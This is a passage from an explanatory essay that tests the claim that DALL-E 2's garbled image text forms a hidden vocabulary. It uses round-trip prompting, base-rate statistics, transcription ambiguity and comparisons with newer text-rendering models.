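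Later results are mixed. *Emergent Communication* (2022) found that topographic similarity did not track generalisation when agents communicated about images. But *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023) found a correlation in a task of reconstructing inputs, and supports the view that compositionality predicts generalisation when the dataset is large enough. Chaabouni and colleagues also found that strongly compositional codes usually generalised well. Of the codes that scored above 0.5 on a measure of whether each position in the message conveys a single attribute, 90% were more than 80% accurate on new combinations.

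The agents' results weaken the case that communication requires composition, but the claim about DALL-E 2 still requires it. A code without word-like parts might describe new scenes very well, but it would not be a vocabulary. The grid tests for such parts directly, because the researcher decides where each string goes and the model cannot encode the scene in some other way.

The results matter more for what a search like Daras and Dimakis's could miss. Chaabouni and colleagues kept some senders fixed and trained new receivers to understand them. The more compositional the code, the faster the new receivers learned it, with correlations as high as 0.87 in their main setting. People who try to decode a model's strings are in a similar position. They test strings one at a time and keep the ones with a recognisable meaning. If a code's symbols only made sense together, they would probably mistake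 it for noise.

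## Does the model read the words it writes?

All the tests so far start from a string that a person typed, so they show only how the model responds to text. Daras and Dimakis went further and wrote that the garbled text in DALL-E 2's pictures "reveals a hidden vocabulary that the model seems to have developed internally". If so, the letters that the model draws when asked for text about vegetables should produce vegetables when someone types them back in. This test, the round trip, is the most direct test of their claim. A string can work as a word in prompts without passing it, but then it isn't evidence that the text in the model's pictures means anything.

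### The return rate and the repeat rate

The test is to ask the model for a picture containing text about a subject, transcribe the string that appears in the picture, and then use that string alone as a prompt with new seeds.

return rate = images showing the subject ÷ images generated from strings drawn for that subject

The base rate is the share of images showing the same subject when the prompts are strings the model drew for *other* subjects. These strings are better controls than random letters because they share whatever is typical of the model's lettering. With ten subjects, five strings per subject and ten images per string, the second step takes 500 images, and each string serves as a control for the other nine subjects. The first prompt fixes the subject before anyone sees what the string produces, so no one can choose the subject to fit the images.

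To have a consistent vocabulary, the model must also write the same strings when a request is repeated. Twenty pictures of "the word vegetables", each from a different seed, make 190 pairs, and the repeat rate is the share of those pairs in which both pictures contain the same string. The rate doesn't have to be 100%, because English has synonyms too, but it should be well above the rate for pairs of pictures about different subjects. If the model writes a new string every time, and each one produces pictures of vegetables when used as a prompt, the letters contain some information about the subject, but no string is a consistent word for it.

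The first prompt, "A book that has the word vegetables written on it", specifies one word. Subtitles for two farmers talking about vegetables could contain almost anything farmers talk about, so it would be less surprising if they changed from seed to seed.

### Farmers and whales

The picture of the farmers contained the string "Vicootes", which produced vegetables when used as a prompt, so that string led back to the original subject. The same picture also contained "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which produced birds. Daras and Dimakis suggest that the farmers may have been talking about birds that interfere with their vegetables. A second run of the farmers prompt gave the string for bugs or pests, which could also interfere with vegetables.

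The story is plausible, but it was devised after the images showed birds. Farmers might equally discuss rain, tractors or dogs, and a test that accepts all of these is very easy to pass. If a string must instead produce the subject named in the original prompt, one of the three passes. The bird string fails, although it is the most reliable of the three as a prompt.

The match was closer when the prompt asked for two whales talking about food. The subtitle in that image, transcribed and used as a new prompt, produced images of seafood. Daras and Dimakis claim only that the drawn text is "sometimes aligned" with the prompt that produced it. Millière, who also gives no counts, is more critical. He writes that most of DALL-E 2's gibberish does not seem reliably associated with specific concepts when someone transcribes it and uses it as a prompt.

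Felton (2022) reports in *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* that Benjamin Hilton repeated the whale prompt until he got a picture with decipherable text, which the first few lacked. The text read "Evve waeles", which Hilton took to be either nonsense or a corruption of "whales". He concluded that Daras "got lucky" when the text from Daras's whale picture happened to produce pictures of food.

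One repeat can't establish that. If drawn strings led back to their subject 30% of the time, which would be an interesting result, a single new string would still fail 70% of the time. Hilton's trial is better evidence on the second requirement, because the same request gave a completely different string. The trial also suggests that a string could pass the test for an uninteresting reason. If "Evve waeles" had produced whales, the most likely reason would be that "waeles" is nearly "whales".

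### Tea leaves and breakfast cereal

*Reading tea leaves*, a post on the machine learning blog AI Weirdness, provides a larger set of independent trials. It asked DALL-E 2 for several pictures likely to contain text, then used eight of the resulting strings as prompts.

| String | Request behind it | What the string produced | Did the subject return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te at Ecnge | A message in tea leaves | Cups of tea, tea growing in the mountains, a stork | Yes |
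| lramioicss | Lucky Charms marshmallow shapes | Marshmallows in one picture, arguably collections of food in five more | Partly |
| crammmuts | The same | Food, often in small round pieces or in bowls | Only as "food" |
| Hamarkys | The same | Food in bowls | Only as "food" |
| cnlomeno | A list of common mammals | Food in bowls, grand architecture | No |
| Callmas | The same | Snails, pinecones, apparently walnuts and tapioca | No |
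| Leotunqualon, Loclaque | A robot saying something profound about language | Invertebrates and food | No |

Three strings drawn for a breakfast cereal produced food, but so did strings drawn for mammals and for a talking robot. Food may simply be common in DALL-E 2's responses to its own gibberish, in which case the cereal strings did no better than the controls. The whale result has the same problem. Seafood is a narrower category than food, but the whale prompt included food, and nobody counted how often other drawn strings produced fish or shellfish.

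Only the tea remains to be explained, and "Te at" contains the letters of "tea" in order. On another attempt, messages from the tea leaves produced pictures of energy drinks or plates of food. The blogger also tried "wltlttf", an old string from a neural network that invented paint colour names, which also produced crisp, identifiable pictures.

The blogger calls these experiments "anything but systematic" and guesses that the drawn text is not random. That seems reasonable, but spelling may be the whole explanation. The list of mammals included the labels "Commmals" and "Almals", which look like pieces of "common" and "mammals". To test whether anything besides spelling matters, a researcher could garble the word "vegetables" by hand, changing about as many letters as the model does, and compare how often the two sets of strings produce images of vegetables. The model's strings would have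 to do so more often than the hand-garbled ones to support the idea of a hidden vocabulary.

### Bach's objection

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach (2022) accepted that the bird string produces images of birds but called its connection to DALL-E 2's written output spurious. On his account, the model draws letters and parts of letters and combines them, which works better for scenes than for text. The results resemble what was requested but are very inconsistent, with different "secret words" every time. He added that a random string can still correspond to a consistent region of the space in which the model represents text.

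Bach therefore accepts that the model reads invented strings consistently, but not that it writes them consistently. He reports no counts, but the few published trials fit his view. When Daras and Dimakis repeated the farmers' prompt, they reported a new string instead of "Vicootes", and the text with Hilton's whales didn't match the text with the first whales. None of these accounts describes DALL-E 2 drawing the same invented string for the same subject on two different seeds. So few repeats can't rule it out, particularly as the farmers' and whales' prompts asked for conversations. Twenty pictures of a book with one word on it would have been a much better test.

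But his description of the strings as "simply random" goes too far, because he also thinks they resemble the request. When used as a prompt, text that partly resembles the request can produce images of the original subject more often than chance, as may have happened with the tea.

### Four images out of ten

In a June 2022 follow-up, Daras reported two more strings, this time with approximate counts. "Tiboer" gave sports and "doitcdces" gave students, each in about 4 images out of 10. The 95% Wilson interval for 4 out of 10 runs from 17% to 69%, so neither string is necessarily weak. The harder problem is that these counts don't show how often other strings would have done as well.

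If b is the base rate for a concept, the chance that a meaningless string shows it in at least 4 of 10 images is:

P(4 or more) = Σ C(10, k) × bᵏ × (1 − b)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 4 to 10

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 10 images show the concept. The last column of the table multiplies this chance by 200, the assumed number of strings searched.

| Base rate | Chance for one string | Expected false finds among 200 strings |
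|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00003 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.013 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 24 |

If the base rate is 2%, luck is an implausible explanation for either string, even after a long search. If it is 10%, a search of this size would turn up at least two such strings about 73% of the time, even if the model had no vocabulary. Whether "tiboer" and "doitcdces" count as vocabulary therefore depends almost entirely on the base rates for sports and students, which are unknown.

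The right base rate also depends on when Daras named the concepts. If he asked for text about sports and then counted the pictures that showed sports, it is the base rate for sports. If he looked at the pictures first and then chose a word to describe them, it is higher.

A name chosen after seeing the images can be made broad enough to fit them. If football, tennis, cycling, swimming and boxing each appear in 2% of the images from nonsense strings, four footballers in ten images would be remarkable. But a footballer, a cyclist and two swimmers can also be called "sports", which has a base rate of 10%, so four matches in ten are less surprising. "Students" is similarly broad, since it could describe many pictures of young people indoors.

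Many other names would also have been acceptable. With 50 possible concepts at 2% each, the 200 strings would give about 0.3 false finds instead of 0.006, because each string has 50 chances to match. The relevant rate is then how often nonsense produces any group of pictures that a viewer can sum up in a word, which is bound to be higher than the rate for students.

A second run would have settled most of this. If 16 of 40 new images for "tiboer" had shown sports, a result that high would occur by chance for fewer than one string in a million, given a base rate of 10%.

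### Reading smeared letters

These figures assume one fixed spelling for each string, but Daras and Dimakis transcribed the letters by hand, as *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary* notes. One could equally read the lettering in their picture of farmers as "Vicootess" and "Apoploe vesire aitais". The picture also contains another scrap of text, something like "Avcopinitegoos", for which the paper reports no result.

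The Independent reports that the whale prompt was the shorter version of the subtitle, without "ahaakes". If words can be dropped, a five-word subtitle gives 31 possible prompts, and doubtful letters add more. If three letters in a word each have two possible readings, there are eight strings to try. At a base rate of 10%, the chance that at least one of the eight reaches 4 images out of 10 is about 10%, compared with 1.3% for a single reading.

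The remedy is to have several people transcribe the letters without knowing the subject, then run every reading as a prompt and report all the results. Software can help when the letters are clear. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) found that two text-recognition programs gave consistent error rates on pictures from newer models. AI systems that judge whole images are riskier. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeGenBench*, warn that such systems frequently accept wrong spellings as correct. A system that does this while transcribing could turn gibberish into the word the researcher asked for.

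### When the lettering is legible

In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) trained generators with text encoders that receive individual letters. These generators beat competitors by more than 30 percentage points on rare words.

Many current models spell well. *LLaDA-Image* lists English scores of 0.956 for both GPT-Image 1 and Qwen-Image 2512 on a test of long passages. If a user asks such a model for a book with the word "vegetables" on it, the model will usually draw "vegetables", and typing that word back in will produce images of vegetables. The model passes both requirements, but with an English word, so the result shows only that it can spell.

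Models also draw real words from the prompt when it doesn't ask for text. In *StepX-OPD* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew unrequested text in 166 images, 21 of which repeated wording from the prompt. A version with further training drew such text in 699 images, with repeats in 218. A repeated word, used as a new prompt, would lead back to the original subject because it is a real word for that subject. The study counted any six consecutive characters from the prompt as a repeat. Researchers could use the same rule to exclude leaked words from a round trip, though it would miss short ones like "tea".

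Models still produce gibberish when nobody has specified the text. *AVGen-Bench* (2026) found it on websites, licence plates and studio backdrops in generated videos. A round trip is still possible with this text, using the scene's topic as the subject. For example, the label on a laboratory beaker might lead back to chemistry. A licence plate would be a poor choice, because the letters on a real one don't mean "car" either.

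Researchers could also look at a script that the model writes badly. FLUX.1 dev, for example, scores 0.607 in English on the long-passage test but 0.005 in Chinese. However, a malformed Chinese character may not exist in any computer's character set, in which case nobody can type it back in as a prompt.

Commercial systems add other processing steps. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a thinking mode that turns a basic prompt into a "thought-through final image", and Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* reports that the system can verify its outputs. The system might therefore correct garbled text before a researcher sees it, or reinterpret the string when the researcher enters it as a prompt.

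Someone tried the farmers' prompt on DALL-E 3 and reported that the method works there too, in a short post about the paper by Daras and Dimakis on the website of Weaviate, a database company. In the post's example, the string "cagama gur gerano" produced a fantasy creature, although the prompt had the farmers talking about vegetables. The post has no counts or control strings, and DALL-E 3 rewrote the prompts it was given, so this is at most a lead to follow up.
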